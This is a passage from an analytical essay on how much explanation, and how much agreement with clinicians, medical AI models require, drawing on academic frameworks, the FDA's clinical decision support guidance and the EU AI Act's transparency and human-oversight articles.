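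Exploratory biomarker research looks for signals that experts don't already use, so rejecting every divergent explanation would defeat its purpose. Researchers still have to decide whether a lead is worth pursuing. In the earlier invented example of an unexpected input, a follow-up analysis became worthwhile only after the ablation test raised the probability of a new signal above the 9% threshold. This low threshold applies only to further research, and a lead has to pass much stricter tests before it changes anyone's care.

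### One standard or several

In *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine*, Raghupathi (2026) argues that the need for explanation depends on the task. He separates clinical reasoning, such as diagnosis and treatment selection, from functional tasks, such as scheduling and equipment maintenance. Clinicians remain responsible for reasoning tasks and need to weigh the model's advice against what they know about the patient. For functional tasks, he thinks performance tests and organisational oversight are enough.

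Raghupathi sorts applications into three tiers by how much authority the AI has over care, whether errors can be reversed and how regulators classify the software. Cancer detection and treatment recommendations are in the top tier and require comprehensive explanations. Sepsis warnings are in the middle tier and require enough information to show why the alert appeared. Scheduling is in the bottom tier. Emergencies are an exception in every tier, since a team treating a cardiac arrest should act first and study the explanation afterwards.

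These tiers set how much explanation to provide, but not how much disagreement to accept. A doctor choosing a cancer treatment might receive a full explanation, find it surprising, and still have no rule for what to do next. The tiers can also obscure differences between actions. For example, a sepsis warning might lead one doctor to take a blood sample and another to move the patient to intensive care.

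The distinction between reasoning and functional tasks is also less reliable than it looks. Raghupathi counts improving the quality of a medical image as a functional task. But software that removes noise from a scan could also remove a small lesion, and radiologists would then have no chance to disagree about it. Performance tests may still be the right safeguard, but they would have to measure lost lesions rather than image sharpness.

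*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) gives agreement a more general role. It reports on workshops with clinicians, regulators and data scientists, run by a group convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. The paper treats explanations as a way to validate a model when nobody has fully specified what it should do, because they can show that its predictions rest on reliable clinical variables and fit clinical knowledge. That is a good argument where clinical knowledge is sound, but a model that repeats the profession's mistakes would also pass this check.

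A pilot study found that explanations of individual predictions increased clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy overall, but the group worried about over-reliance and did not want clinicians to defer to explanations.

Alattal and colleagues also hold that developers should prefer an interpretable model when it performs about as well as a black box. Their own test shows that whether it does depends on the action the prediction would prompt. They trained three models to identify heart attack risk in 10,000 synthetic patients based on UK primary care records. Logistic regression, the easiest to interpret, had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 0.80 for a neural network. When logistic regression labelled someone as high-risk, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 83% for the random forest and 43% for the neural network.

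Suppose a doctor uses the label to offer a cheap preventive drug, with a harm of 0.5 and a benefit of 1. All three models meet the resulting threshold of 0.33, so the readable one is a reasonable choice. For an invasive procedure with a harm of 2 and the same benefit, the threshold is 0.67, and only the random forest meets it. A developer could raise logistic regression's cutoff for labeling a patient high-risk, which would probably make its high-risk labels more reliable, but it would miss more of the people who need help.

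Others would apply one standard to every clinical task. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* makes plausibility a condition for every purpose of explanation. Jin and colleagues reject plausibility as a criterion for explanation methods in any critical task, and people who favour validation instead of explanation would require evidence that every model works.

Lago and colleagues take a position between these views. They would apply their four criteria, which include plausibility, to every explanation in a medical device. But they also want developers to state the audience and the task, because an explanation that suits one task may not suit another. For example, a heatmap for a yes-or-no diagnosis only has to pick out important regions, while a heatmap for software that outlines a tumour has to explain decisions about individual pixels.

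It makes sense to require faithful explanations in every task where clinicians will use them, because an explanation that misreports the model is no use to a surgeon or a researcher. A single standard is also easy for auditors to apply, and a developer can't avoid it by describing a treatment tool as a screening tool. But the required level of agreement with clinicians should vary by task, since the same divergence can be a warning in one task and the purpose of the work in another. A hospital can deal with mislabelled tools by basing the agreement threshold on what staff will do with the prediction.

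### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to addressing this question in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on software that gives clinicians recommendations. The guidance explains when such software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device and is therefore not regulated as one. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, is final but not legally binding, though it interprets a binding statute.

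To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG. It must work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decision rather than direct it. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

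To meet that last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and their relevance, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and report the results of clinical studies. The display should also show information about the particular patient, including missing or unexpected data. A doctor would then know, for example, that a dementia prediction did not use an amyloid scan because the patient never had one.

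None of this requires the clinician to agree with the recommendation or its basis. The review is meant to let clinicians use their own judgement, which they can do only if they are free to disagree. The criterion is also only a condition for exemption from device regulation, so not every medical model has to meet it. The glioma, chest X-ray, retinal and knee models in the earlier studies would not qualify for the exemption however good their explanations were, because they all analyse images.

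The guidance does treat unfamiliar inputs differently. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a standard blood test. If the software also uses genetic variants without "established relevance" to the recommendation, it stays under FDA oversight. Unfamiliar inputs therefore bring more scrutiny rather than a ban, much as the threshold rule would suggest.

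The FDA says information can be relevant whether or not clinicians commonly discuss it, as long as well-accepted sources such as peer-reviewed research or clinical guidelines support its relevance. A model could therefore use an input that most doctors ignore but good studies support. It could also use only accepted inputs and still rank them in an order that surprises doctors.

Under the guidance, the cardiovascular software remains under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also warns that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the wording under which time-critical software automatically failed the criterion about supporting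 a decision, but it still considers urgency when judging whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation.

This fits with Raghupathi's exception for emergencies. If the bedside team has no time to question an explanation, someone has to examine the model more thoroughly before the hospital uses it.

*Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the FDA issued in 2024 with Health Canada and the MHRA, gives principles for software that is a medical device. The regulators consider it valuable to tell users how a model reaches its output when that information is "available and easily understood". They also recommend disclosing known biases, ways the device can fail and gaps in the data, with the details depending on the device's risks and its users' needs. These principles are good practices rather than legal requirements, and they don't include agreement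 with experts.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives more detailed advice on what manufacturers should submit. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FDA wants people beyond the immediate users to understand the device's design and logic and how to interpret its outputs. The agency still labelled the guidance a draft in July 2026 and has listed the final version among its lower priorities for planned guidance.

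The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, including many medical devices. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Raghupathi describes the Act as requiring explanations that help users understand and oversee outputs. But neither article requires those explanations to match what an expert would say, and the power to override implies that people will sometimes disagree with the system.

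These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and the 2028 date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, a European hospital that wants to know what an imaging model relies on may have to ask for that information in the purchase contract.
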